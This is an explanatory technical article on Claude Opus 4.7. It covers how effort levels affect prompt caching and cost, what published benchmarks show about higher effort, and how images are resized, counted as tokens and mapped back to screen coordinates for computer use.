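Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can be expensive because it can lose the savings from the prompt cache. The server has to process the whole prompt before the model can answer. The cache saves the result of that processing, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses that result at a fraction of the price.

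Martin (2026) explains in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that the server writes the effort setting into the prompt ahead of the developer's content. Changing the level therefore changes the start of the prompt, and the cached copy of everything after it may no longer be usable. On Opus 4.7, rereading a cached conversation of 200,000 tokens costs $0.10, while processing and caching it again costs $1.25, so lowering the effort for one simple question can easily cost more than it saves.

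Anthropic's advice on switching effort levels during a task has changed. The release-day guide for Opus 4.7 told Claude Code users they could do this to manage their token use. The later *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* recommends choosing the model and effort before starting, because changing either can break the cache. The later advice is better for long sessions, but in a short one breaking the cache costs only a few cents.

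Users who need to change the level can avoid an extra cache break by waiting until the cache will break anyway. Martin's example is compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Effort also affects caching for subagents, which can share the main conversation's cache only if they use the same model and effort level.

Newer models have a better solution called per-message effort, which Anthropic describes as a beta feature. The developer inserts a system message with the new level where it should take effect, so the earlier text stays the same and the cache stays valid. This works on Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and several other recent models, but Anthropic doesn't list it for Opus 4.7.

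### Anthropic's coding chart

Anthropic supported its launch claims with a chart from an internal agentic coding evaluation, which plots the model's score against the tokens it used at each effort level. Anthropic says token usage improved "across all effort levels", which would mean that Opus 4.7 uses tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 even though it thinks more at high effort.

Anthropic notes under the chart that the model works alone from a single prompt in this test, so the results may not apply to interactive coding. In interactive sessions, Opus 4.7 reasons more after each new user message, which improves its work but uses more tokens. The test therefore leaves out the situation in which the new model is likely to be more expensive. Anthropic also ran the test itself and didn't publish the tasks.

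Tests by Artificial Analysis offer some outside support for the efficiency claim. With both models at max effort, Opus 4.7 used fewer output tokens than Opus 4.6, even after accounting for the new tokenizer. This result doesn't show whether the same is true at high or xhigh, where most people use the model.

### An independent test of high against xhigh

The best outside evidence on the new level is *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026). Mehta had coding agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board for team meetings, with live updates, comments, and cards that users can drag between columns. 48 of the runs used Opus 4.7, half at high effort and half at xhigh.

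A human evaluator scored 14 features in each finished application, for a maximum of 42 points. A feature earned three points if it worked the first time, two if the model fixed it after one message describing the fault, and one if it never worked.

In the main comparison, with 18 runs at each level, the average score rose only from 41.0 at high to 41.8 at xhigh. The share of runs in which everything worked the first time rose much more:

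| Condition | Perfect first time, high | Perfect first time, xhigh | Median cost, high | Median cost, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 |
| With a browser testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 |
| With a long design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 | $5.17 |
| With a short design prompt (added later) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 | $4.73 |

The first three rows show Mehta's main result, a rise from 28% to 89%. Over the same runs, corrective messages fell from 16 to 3. Most of the failures at high effort involved installing packages or running the application in Docker, which packages software with everything it needs. A plain run cost 27 cents more at xhigh, which is very little if it saves a developer from diagnosing a broken installation.

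In the last row, a one-paragraph request for an attractive interface cancelled the benefit of xhigh, even though the longer design prompt had cancelled only part of it. With six runs per condition, it's hard to say how much of that is chance. Mehta ran this condition several weeks later and left it out of the headline figures. With it included, the share of perfect runs still rises from 25% to 71% with xhigh.

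In the plain condition, the model wrote about 46,000 output tokens at high and 45,000 at xhigh, although Anthropic tells users to expect noticeably more at xhigh. The model may have planned more at the start and repaired less at the end at that setting, but the study can't confirm this.

The study covers only one application and relies on one human evaluator for the features. Mehta used Claude Code version 2.1.132, which came after the release that removed April's harmful length instruction, so the instruction shouldn't have affected the results. The study supports Anthropic's choice of xhigh for this kind of coding, though it didn't include max.

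### Is max worth the extra cost?

Anthropic says that max effort on Opus 4.7 brings diminishing returns, so each additional token improves the result less. It also says that the model is more prone to overthinking at max, where it deliberates for longer than the task deserves and may give a worse answer. Most published tests of these claims use later Claude models, so they are evidence about max in general but only indirect evidence about Opus 4.7.

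The evidence for diminishing returns from higher effort is strong. Martin reports that Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort and about 61% at max on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Moving from the next-highest level to max added half a point, which is within the test's normal variation, and cost 46% more.

Independent researchers found something similar on Opus 5.5. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), the model had to give ranges for unknown quantities in experiments, and the score penalised ranges that were too wide or missed the true value. Compared with the default of medium, high made the score 2.9 times better and xhigh made it 28 times better. The model's median output grew from 5,100 tokens at high to 47,000 at xhigh. Max gave the same gain as xhigh at about twice the cost.

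Returns can start to shrink well below max effort. On the data-analysis tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high and 4.0 from high to xhigh. Opus 4.8 levelled off even earlier on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, scoring 62.2% at low, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, got no score at max because the requests kept timing out.

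Some tasks still benefit from max effort, despite diminishing returns. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests spatial tasks, Opus 5 succeeded on 35.0% of 180 tasks at low effort and 50.6% at max, while the cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21. The step from high to max added 6.1 points, more than the step from low to medium, but each point took more than twice as many extra tokens. The researchers didn't test xhigh, which might have delivered most of that gain for less money. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max on ARC-AGI-2, and the same score for both levels on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

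It's much harder to show that max makes answers worse. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in particle physics, Opus 5.5 averaged 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max, and a session at max cost $69 compared with $34 at the default. But there were only three sessions per level, and the three at medium ranged from 8% to 89%, so the researchers correctly conclude that they can't tell those levels apart. On ARC-AGI-2, LLM Reference repeats official figures of 93.75% for Fable 5.2 at xhigh and 92.5% at max, a difference that could also be chance.

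A larger study, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), compared effort levels on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 but not Opus 4.7. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at a lower level. All eight did this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands. These reversals may reflect chance rather than overthinking, because the researchers ran each agentic task only once per level. When they repeated some tasks four times, reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

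Their evidence of wasted effort is better. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at every level, xhigh cost about three times as much as low. This result counts against Hallie's claim that Claude generally won't inflate its token use on simple tasks at higher effort. The model did more checking, but that didn't change whether it succeeded on these tasks.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a check shows the answer is wrong. In their tests, this matched or beat the highest level on every model and benchmark, and it was cheaper for most of the commercial models. The method depends on a reliable check, such as a good set of tests for a program. A market report has no such check, and a user who can't recognise a bad answer won't know when to raise the effort.

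A test also has to be hard enough to show a benefit from higher effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 got full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels.

For most work with Opus 4.7, xhigh is the highest effort level worth using. Max is worth paying for only after users' own tests show a gain over xhigh, as Anthropic also recommends.

### How the advice changed on later models

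Anthropic changed its recommendations with almost every new Opus:

| Model | API default | Claude Code default | Suggested start for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | Xhigh | Xhigh |
| Opus 4.8 | High | High | Xhigh |
| Opus 5 | High | High | High |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | Medium | Medium |

In its current documentation, Anthropic recommends starting Fable 5.2 at high effort and moving to xhigh for the hardest long-running work, where users have measured a gain. Anthropic says most of the capability is already there at high, and that gains above it are uneven.

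Opus 4.7 is the only model that defaults to xhigh in Claude Code. Anthropic chose this default nine days after abandoning the medium default on Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, medium had been only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but users said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it themselves for simple work. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people on the Pro plan couldn't change the effort level in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, or in the desktop app.

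With Opus 5.5, Anthropic returned in September to medium, the level it had dropped in April. Anthropic says it calibrates the scale separately for each model, so medium on Opus 5.5 doesn't mean the same thing as medium on the earlier model. It also says that Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work, but gives no scores for that comparison. The results in *SciResearch-Eval* and *Argo-Bench* suggest that medium is still too low for some hard research and data tasks, even if it suits ordinary coding.

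Hallie says that Opus 4.8 at its default effort produces better results than Opus 4.7 at its default, for about the same number of tokens. If she means the Claude Code defaults, then high on Opus 4.8 uses about as many tokens as xhigh on Opus 4.7, and the same effort name means different token use on the two models.

Anthropic's advice is also sometimes inconsistent. In its developer documentation, Anthropic recommends starting at high on Opus 5, but on the app's help page it recommends trying xhigh first for complex coding on "Opus 4.7 or newer". Anthropic probably wrote the help page advice for Opus 4.7 and never narrowed it. The guidance for each model is more reliable.

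An effort level that worked on one model is therefore a poor guide to the right level for the next. Someone who moves from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 and keeps xhigh will probably pay for more work than the task needs, while someone who moves from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.7 and keeps medium may get careless results. Anthropic recommends an effort sweep, which means running the same set of real tasks at several levels and comparing quality, time and cost.

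Claude Code now saves the chosen level separately for each model, which prevents some of these mistakes. It still carries the level over in one case, when Opus 5.5's safety filters move a flagged cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8. A user on Opus 5.5's default level, medium, then ends up one level below Opus 4.8's default and has to run `/effort` to raise it.

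## How images are resized, counted and located

Each image adds input tokens, and the number depends only on the image's size and the model's image limits. Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with higher limits, which apply automatically to every request.

Resizing affects coordinates as well as cost. When the model gives a position in an image, such as the centre of a button, it uses the coordinates of the version it received, which may be smaller than the original. A program that doesn't correct for the difference in size will click in the wrong place.

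### From upload to patches

A developer can send Opus 4.7 a JPEG, PNG, GIF or WebP file of up to 8,000 pixels on each side. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels. Each patch is one visual token, which Anthropic bills at the normal input rate.

Anthropic's servers prepare the image in three steps:

1. They shrink the image if it exceeds either of two limits, keeping its proportions.
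2. They add empty pixels along the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28.
3. They cut the result into patches.

The number of visual tokens is therefore

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is 35.7 patches wide and 35.7 patches high. Padding makes that 36 each way, and 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Only the dimensions count, so compressing the file makes the upload smaller but saves no tokens.

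The two limits in the first step are:

| Limit | Claude models before 4.7 | Opus 4.7 and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Longest side | 1,568 pixels | 2,576 pixels |
| Visual tokens | 1,568 | 4,784 |

The number 1,568 appears twice for the older models, but it counts pixels in the first row and patches in the second.

An oversized image shrinks to the largest size that satisfies both limits. Images within the limits keep their original size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes a short program that calculates the reduced size. It tests possible lengths for the longer side, halving the range each time.

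For nearly all photos and screenshots, the token limit determines the resized dimensions. Opus 4.6, for example, receives a 1920×1080 screenshot at 1456×819. Applying only the limit on the longest side would give 1568×882, but that size would need 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, which is too many.

An image can exceed the token limit even when both sides are short enough. An A4 invoice scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075×1520 pixels, so both sides are under 1,568, but it covers 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. For Opus 4.6, the servers shrink it to 924×1307 and pad the height to 1,316. Opus 4.7 receives the scan at full size because 2,145 is below its limit of 4,784.

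The limit on the longest side matters for long, narrow images. A full-page capture of a website might measure 1280×8000 pixels. Opus 4.7 shrinks it to 412×2576, which uses only 1,380 tokens but reduces 16-pixel-tall letters to about 5 pixels. Cutting the capture into four pieces of 1280×2000 preserves every pixel. The pieces use 13,248 tokens in total, which is reasonable if the text would otherwise be unreadable.

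### Three times the area, less than twice the detail

The advertised maximum of about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the old one, follows from the token limits. Each patch contains 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the new limit of 4,784 patches allows 3,750,656 pixels. The old limit of 1,568 patches allowed 1,229,312 pixels, so the new maximum is 3.05 times as large.

This is a ratio of areas, but the ratio of side lengths is more useful for small print. The largest 16:9 screenshot that Opus 4.6 could receive was 1,456 pixels wide, while Opus 4.7 can receive one that is 2,576 pixels wide. Each side has about 1.8 times as many pixels, so a letter in the screenshot is about 1.8 times as tall.

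Scanned documents gain by about the same factor. An A4 invoice scanned at 300 dots per inch (dpi) measures 2480×3508 pixels, which is too large for either model. Opus 4.6 receives it at 924×1307, equivalent to a 112 dpi scan, and Opus 4.7 receives it at 1623×2296, or 196 dpi. Eight-point type is about 22 pixels tall for Opus 4.7, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Scanning a whole page at much more than 200 dpi therefore doesn't help Opus 4.7 unless the developer crops the scan before sending it.

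Megapixels are only a rough guide to whether an image will fit. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* lists the limits for Opus 4.7 as 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 3.75 megapixels in total. A 1936×1936 image is within both limits, but it extends slightly into a 70th row and a 70th column of patches, so it needs 4,900 tokens and the servers still shrink it. Developers can use the patch formula to find the exact size.

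### What an image costs

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cost $5 per million input tokens, so any difference in the price of an image comes from the number of visual tokens:

| Original image | Size on Opus 4.6 | Tokens | Cost per 1,000 images | Size on Opus 4.7 | Tokens | Cost per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000×1000 | Unchanged | 1,296 | $6.48 | Unchanged | 1,296 | $6.48 |
| 1920×1080 | 1456×819 | 1,560 | $7.80 | Unchanged | 2,691 | $13.46 |
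| 3840×2160 | 1456×819 | 1,560 | $7.80 | 2576×1449 | 4,784 | $23.92 |

The square image fits within the old limits, so its token count doesn't change. The full-HD screenshot uses 72% more tokens on Opus 4.7, and the 4K screenshot uses about three times as many.

Opus 4.6 shrank full-HD and 4K screenshots to the same size, so both used the same number of tokens and the extra detail of the 4K screen was lost. Opus 4.7 still reduces a 4K screenshot's width and height by about a third. Of the common screen sizes, 2560×1440 is the largest that the model receives unchanged. A screenshot of that size covers 92 × 52 = 4,784 patches, so it uses as many tokens as a 4K one.

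A single 4K image costs only about 2.4 cents, but costs add up in agentic runs because every request resends the earlier images. If an agent takes 20 screenshots of a full-HD screen, one per request, and its software keeps them all, the 20 requests together contain 210 images. Without caching, those images use 565,110 visual tokens ($2.83) on Opus 4.7, compared with 327,600 ($1.64) on Opus 4.6. Caching would make both runs much cheaper.

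Some cost calculators still use the formula Anthropic gave developers in October 2025, which estimates the tokens in an image by dividing its number of pixels by 750. For a full-HD screenshot this gives 2,765 tokens, which is within 3% of the correct count for Opus 4.7. Calculators that still apply the old cap of about 1,600 tokens per image are less accurate, and underestimate the cost of a 4K screenshot by two thirds.

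Later models kept the higher limits, and the cost of an image now depends on each model's prices. Anthropic estimates that a thousand 4K images cost about $19.14 on Opus 5.5.

### How the model gives positions

When an agent controls a computer, the developer's software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a tool call to click at a certain point. The software then clicks there. Other programs ask the model for bounding boxes, which are rectangles around parts of an image. An invoice program might ask for a box around the total so that an employee can check it against the original.

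In both cases the model gives positions in pixels. The point (0, 0) is the top-left corner of the image. The first number increases to the right and the second downwards. A box needs two points, for example its top-left and bottom-right corners. Anthropic advises developers to ask explicitly for pixel coordinates in the prompt.

The coordinates refer to the image after any shrinking. If the servers didn't shrink the image, the developer can use the coordinates directly. Otherwise, the developer has to convert each point back to the original image's scale. The padding doesn't move any points because it is only on the right and bottom edges.

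### The one-to-one claim

At launch, Anthropic's *Model Migration Guide* stated that Opus 4.7's coordinates "now map 1:1 to actual image pixels", which suggested that developers no longer needed to convert them.

This is true only for images within the limits. It was already true of small images on older models, but many more images now qualify. These include full-HD and 2560×1440 screenshots, which cover a lot of computer use. A 4K screenshot exceeds the limits, as does a 2880×1800 capture from a high-resolution laptop.

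Anthropic's guide to computer use contradicts the claim. According to the guide, oversized images are still shrunk on Opus 4.7, and mismatched coordinates are the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Anthropic added its detailed page on coordinates on 25 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Docs* (2026). That was ten weeks after the release of Opus 4.7, a long time to leave developers with a rule that fails on 4K screens without producing an error.

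### A click on a 4K screen

Suppose an agent has to press a "Save" button centred at (2400, 1440) on a 3840×2160-pixel screen. The software sends the screenshot at full size, and the servers shrink it to 2576×1449. The model returns the button's position in the smaller image, which is (1610, 966).

To find the button on the real screen, the software multiplies each coordinate by the original size and divides by the resized one:

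- Horizontal: 1610 × 3840 / 2576 = 2400
- Vertical: 966 × 2160 / 1449 = 1440

A program that relied on the one-to-one claim would click at (1610, 966) on the real screen, 790 pixels too far left and 474 pixels too high, and miss the button even though the model had located it correctly.

Smaller mistakes in the conversion are harder to notice. If the software divides by the padded height of 1,456 instead of 1,449, the click lands about 7 pixels too high. A click that far off would still hit a large button but could select the wrong row in a dense table.

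Software written for an older model can also break when it moves to Opus 4.7. On Opus 4.6, a program that sends full-HD screenshots has to multiply each coordinate by about 1.32, because the model works with an image scaled down to 1456×819. Opus 4.7 receives the full 1920×1080 image and returns coordinates that need no conversion. If the developer changes only the model name, the program still multiplies the coordinates, and a click meant for the centre of the screen, (960, 540), lands at about (1266, 712).

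High-density displays need one more conversion. On many laptops, the operating system measures mouse positions in units of two physical pixels, while the screenshot contains every physical pixel. The software must therefore divide the converted coordinates by two before it moves the mouse.

Conversion also requires the dimensions of the original image, which a developer doesn't have for a PDF because the servers turn each page into an image at a size the developer can't control. A developer who needs boxes on a PDF page can convert the page to an image and send that instead.

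A click can miss its target even when the software converts the coordinates correctly. Anthropic calls the model's coordinates approximate and advises developers to check them before relying on them. After a click, the software can take another screenshot to check whether the expected window opened. The model can also return a point slightly outside the image, so the software should move that point to the nearest edge before converting it.

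### When to shrink images first

If an image exceeds the limits, it is almost always a good idea to shrink it before sending it. The servers would shrink it anyway, so the model loses no detail, and the smaller upload lets the response start sooner. The developer's copy is also the same size as the model's, so the model's coordinates apply to it without conversion. A program that clicks on a larger screen still has to convert the coordinates, but it knows both sizes.

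Developers should resize to the exact dimensions from Anthropic's program and leave the padding to the servers. Adding it themselves gains nothing.

Shrinking an image below the limits saves money but loses detail. A full-HD screenshot reduced to 1456×819 uses 1,560 tokens on Opus 4.7, the same number the full-size screenshot used on Opus 4.6. Reduced to 1280×720, it uses 1,196. Shrinking is reasonable for a photo that only needs a caption or for an interface with large buttons. Anthropic recommends keeping the higher resolution for computer use, detailed screenshots and dense documents.

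The launch-time *Model Migration Guide* advises against adding this kind of shrinking by default when moving to Opus 4.7. This is sensible because shrinking every image may remove the main reason for switching. It is better to count the tokens in a sample of typical images and test whether the model gives the same answers with smaller versions.

Cropping is often better than shrinking. If a program needs only the total at the bottom of an invoice, it can send the bottom quarter of the scan at full resolution. At 300 dots per inch, that quarter measures 2480×877 pixels, which is within the limits. It uses 2,848 tokens, compared with 4,756 for the shrunken whole page, and its text is about 50% taller. However, the program has to know where the total is, and the model can't use anything on the rest of the page.

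Anthropic warns that the model may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels. Heavy JPEG compression can also blur text, especially if several programs compress the same file in turn.

### Requests with many images

A request to Opus 4.7 can contain up to 600 images. Anthropic raised this limit from 100 on 13 March for requests that use the 1-million-token context window (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Models with a 200,000-token window are still limited to 100 images per request, and the Claude app accepts up to 20 per message.

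The higher resolution and the higher image count are hard to use together, because large images fill the context window long before a request reaches 600. At 4,784 tokens each, 209 images use almost the whole window and leave no room for a useful answer. To fit 600 images, a developer has to keep the average below about 1,660 tokens, which is close to the old maximum for a single image.

A stricter size limit applies when a request contains more than 20 images. Anthropic advises keeping both sides of every image to 3,000 pixels or less, up from 2,000 pixels in October 2025. If an image exceeds the limit, the API rejects the whole request instead of shrinking the image, and returns an error that mentions "many-image requests".

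This limit can stop an agent partway through a task, because the count includes images from earlier turns and screenshots returned by tools. An agent that keeps all its 4K screenshots in the conversation at full size can work normally for 20 screenshots and fail on the 21st. Shrinking each screenshot to fit Opus 4.7's limits prevents this, because no side is then longer than 2,576 pixels. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, PDFs and other documents also count towards the 20.

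Anthropic's API also limits file size, to 10 MB per image and 128 MB per request. Bedrock's limit is 5 MB per image. Developers can upload an image once through Anthropic's Files API and refer to it by an identifier in later requests. This keeps the requests small but doesn't reduce the token count, because the model still processes the image each time.

### An error instead of silent resizing

By default, the API doesn't tell a developer that it has shrunk an image. Anthropic later added an option that turns resizing into an error. The developer adds a `transformations` field to the image and sets `oversized_image` to `error`:

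`"transformations": {"oversized_image": "error"}`

If the image is too large, the API rejects the request with a 400 error that includes the image's dimensions and the largest size that would fit. The program can then shrink the image to that size and retry. With this setting, a full-HD screenshot causes an error on Opus 4.6 but works on Opus 4.7. If the request names several models, such as a fallback for when the first refuses, the image must fit every model's limits.

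The option is most useful as protection against later changes. A program may shrink its screenshots correctly today but start to miss its targets when someone connects a larger monitor or switches to an older model. With the option on, the program stops at once and the developer can see why. Each image has its own setting, so a program can turn the option on for the screenshot it will click on and let the servers shrink a company logo.

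The option doesn't work for PDF pages. If the program supplies images by web address or file identifier, the error doesn't show which image was too large. Developers can check images in advance with Anthropic's token-counting service, but only if the request includes the image data.

With Anthropic's newer toolsets for controlling computers and browsers, the API always rejects an oversized screenshot with an error instead of resizing it, so the developer has to shrink it first. Anthropic launched these toolsets in August for Opus 4.8 and several newer models, but not for Opus 4.7. Developers who use Opus 4.7 to control a computer therefore have to guard against silent resizing themselves.

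## What the higher image resolution improved

Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on every visual test for which Anthropic published both scores at launch. The gains ranged from less than 2 to almost 22 percentage points, and the largest was on a test of finding small buttons and icons on large screens.

The improvement comes partly from higher resolution and partly from changes in how Anthropic trained the model. On the one test where the two causes can be roughly separated, each accounts for about half of the gain.

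### XBOW's clicking test

The most quoted result comes from XBOW, a company whose AI agents look for security holes by trying to break into customers' software with permission. XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, said in a statement on Anthropic's launch page that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on its "visual-acuity benchmark", compared with 54.5% for Opus 4.6.

*Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW's benchmark of 200 cases from real login workflows. XBOW's agents often have to log in to websites. Each case shows several small buttons, and it should be obvious which one to click, but the model has to give coordinates that hit it. Opus 4.7 hit the right button in 197 cases and Opus 4.6 in 109.

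The test therefore measures precise clicking, not general visual ability. besthub.dev's *Claude Opus 4.7’s Visual and Long‑Context Leap* overstates the result by describing it as a rise in the model's visual ability from about 50% to nearly 100%.

XBOW had stopped using Opus 4.6 for logins because its missed clicks slowed them down. Opus 4.7 was better at logging in than earlier models, even with unchanged prompts. XBOW ran the test on its own cases, and Anthropic used the result in its launch material, so the evidence is not fully independent. But a difference of 88 cases out of 200 is far too large to be due to chance.

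Higher resolution may not be the main cause of the jump. According to Ziegler, recent Opus models had been getting worse at this test before Opus 4.7. Those models all had the same image limits, so something else caused the decline, and part of the jump may come from Opus 4.7 regaining a skill that older models had.

The size of the screenshots also matters, but Ziegler doesn't give it. If XBOW used a browser window of 1280×720, a common size, the screenshots were small enough for both models to receive them unchanged, so the higher limit made no difference.

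### Anthropic's tests at launch

The launch scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's report on the model. Opus 4.7 used adaptive thinking at max effort, and Anthropic averaged its scores over five runs.

| Test | Image tools | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding screen elements) | None | 57.7% | 79.5% | 21.8 |
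| ScreenSpot-Pro | Python | 83.1% | 87.6% | 4.5 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | None | 69.1% | 82.1% | 13.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Python | 84.7% | 91.0% | 6.3 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Zoom | 72.7% | 78.0% | 5.3 |

A model with access to Python can crop and enlarge part of the original image, which partly makes up for a low limit on image resolution.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the tests. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional applications, such as design and programming software. The model receives a high-resolution screenshot and an instruction, and has to locate the element the instruction refers to. On average, these elements cover less than 0.1% of the screen. CharXiv uses 1,000 questions about charts from scientific papers, and answering them usually takes several steps of reasoning.

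The gap between the models is much smaller when both can use tools. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Python added 25 points to Opus 4.6's score but only 8 to Opus 4.7's, and Opus 4.6 with Python beat Opus 4.7 without it. Developers whose software already crops images will therefore probably see a much smaller improvement from the new model. They may still save time, since every crop needs another tool call.

OSWorld tests whole tasks, such as editing documents and managing files, on a Linux computer with a 1920×1080 screen. Only Opus 4.7 receives screenshots of that size unchanged. But the models could also zoom in, and the score depends on planning as well as vision. The 5.3-point gain could come from the higher resolution, the zooming or the planning.

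Two other launch results are weak evidence about vision:

- **SWE-bench Multimodal** adds screenshots and design drawings to programming tasks. The score rose from 27.1% to 34.5%, but Opus 4.7 improved even more on SWE-Bench Pro, so better programming may explain the whole gain.
- **OfficeQA Pro** covers questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic reported a rise from 57.1% to 80.6%. In the version it describes for Opus 4.8, however, the models work from extracted text instead of page images, and Opus 4.7 scores only 65.0%.

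### More pixels or better training?

According to secondary accounts of its report, Anthropic seems to have run two tests on one model with the same images at both sizes, which is the best way to isolate the effect of resolution.

On ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* attributes a rise from 69.0% to 79.5% to resolution alone. besthub.dev lists a separate rise from 57.7% to 69.0% at low resolution. Since 57.7% is the score of Opus 4.6, the figure of 69.0% is almost certainly Opus 4.7 with images at the old size:

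| Model | Image limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Old | 57.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | Old | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | New | 79.5% |

On this reading, the new model gained 11.3 points without any extra pixels, and the extra pixels added another 10.5. "Better training" is a loose name for the first gain, which includes the effect of every change between the models other than image resolution.

The split is also specific to these models. Nobody can test Opus 4.6 at the new resolution, and it might have gained more or less from larger images than Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7 might also do slightly worse on small images than a model trained only on small ones, which would make the effect of resolution look larger than it is.

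The second test, LAB-Bench FigQA, has 181 questions about figures from biology papers. The same blog post attributes a rise from 74.0% to 78.6%, or about eight more correct answers, to the higher resolution. That is less than half the gain on ScreenSpot-Pro. Many of these questions probably depend more on interpreting a figure than on seeing its smallest details, and some figures may already have fitted within the old limits.

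Opus 4.7 with the higher resolution limits scored better on CharXiv, OSWorld and XBOW's test than the old model with the old limits, but the published scores don't show how much of the gain came from the resolution and how much from the model. Developers can measure the effect of resolution on their own images by sending Opus 4.7 each one twice, once at full size and once shrunk to the old limits.

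### Which images gain most

A square element that covers 0.1% of a 4K screen is about 91 pixels wide. After the servers shrink the screenshot, the element is about 35 pixels wide for Opus 4.6, covering about one and a half patches, and 61 pixels wide for Opus 4.7, covering almost five.

Small text becomes unreadable sooner when an image is shrunk. A letter 18 pixels tall on that screen shrinks to 7 pixels for Opus 4.6 and 12 for Opus 4.7. At 7 pixels, the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 can disappear, and the model can then only guess from context. That works for an ordinary word but not for an invoice number.

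Higher resolution isn't needed to recognise a dog that fills half a photograph, because the dog is still hundreds of pixels wide after the image is shrunk to the old limit. The extra pixels would help only with small details, such as the number on the dog's collar. They also can't add detail that the original lacks, so a blurred scan stays blurred.

Research on zooming supports this explanation. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) describes a method that enlarges part of a screenshot when a model is unsure where to click. The method helped most on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has the highest-resolution screens of the benchmarks tested, and least on ordinary phone and web screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro, icons gained slightly more than text (12.5% versus 11.1%), so small symbols may benefit at least as much as small print. The study didn't use Claude models, but zooming and a higher image limit both give a model more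 pixels for the same target.

Solve Intelligence, an Anthropic customer that makes software for patent work, reported major improvements in reading chemical structures and technical diagrams. Higher resolution should help with dense images like these, but the company gave no scores.

Some visual questions are hard for reasons unrelated to resolution. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4.7 scored 50.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. These questions are probably hard mainly because they require specialist knowledge.

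### Errors that remain

Without tools, Opus 4.7 still missed about one target in five on ScreenSpot-Pro. It showed other weaknesses on two chart tests that Anthropic first reported with Opus 4.8.

ChartMuseum has 1,162 questions that require visual judgement, such as comparing unlabelled shapes or following a line across a chart. Opus 4.7 scored 70.3% without tools and 85.9% with Python, so Python removed about half of its errors. Code can enlarge a crowded area or measure the height of a bar, so the improvement suggests that many of the errors came from imprecise reading rather than misunderstanding the question.

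ChartQAPro has 1,948 questions about charts from 157 sources, including some whose answers aren't in the chart. With Python, Opus 4.7's score rose only from 67.6% to 69.8%, so most of the remaining errors probably have little to do with small details. The model may give an answer when the chart doesn't contain one, or the automatic grading may reject some reasonable answers.

Independent tests of Opus 4.7 don't always use its full resolution. *GUI-Lens* (2026) tested a method in which a model proposes a crop, checks it, and then locates the target inside it. The study limited images for Opus 4.7 to 2,000 pixels on the long edge, which for a widescreen image is about 60% of the pixels the model can receive. It also allowed only 15 steps per task on OSWorld, whereas Anthropic allowed 100. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

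The clearest recent evidence on counting and spatial relations comes from other Claude models. Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, generated simple puzzles of three kinds and tested Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than Opus 4.7, along with 30 people who answered a smaller set of questions:

| Puzzle | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which faces of a cube are opposite each other once it is folded | 53.3% | 80.8% |
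| How many cubes are in a stack with some hidden | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| How many separate groups of touching cells are in a grid | 7.3% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on all three but worse than the people. Lin found that the models made errors both in reconstructing the picture and in reasoning about it. Higher resolution probably wouldn't fix most of these errors, since it doesn't reveal hidden cubes. Opus 4.7 might score higher or lower than Sonnet 5, but it's still worth checking its object counts.

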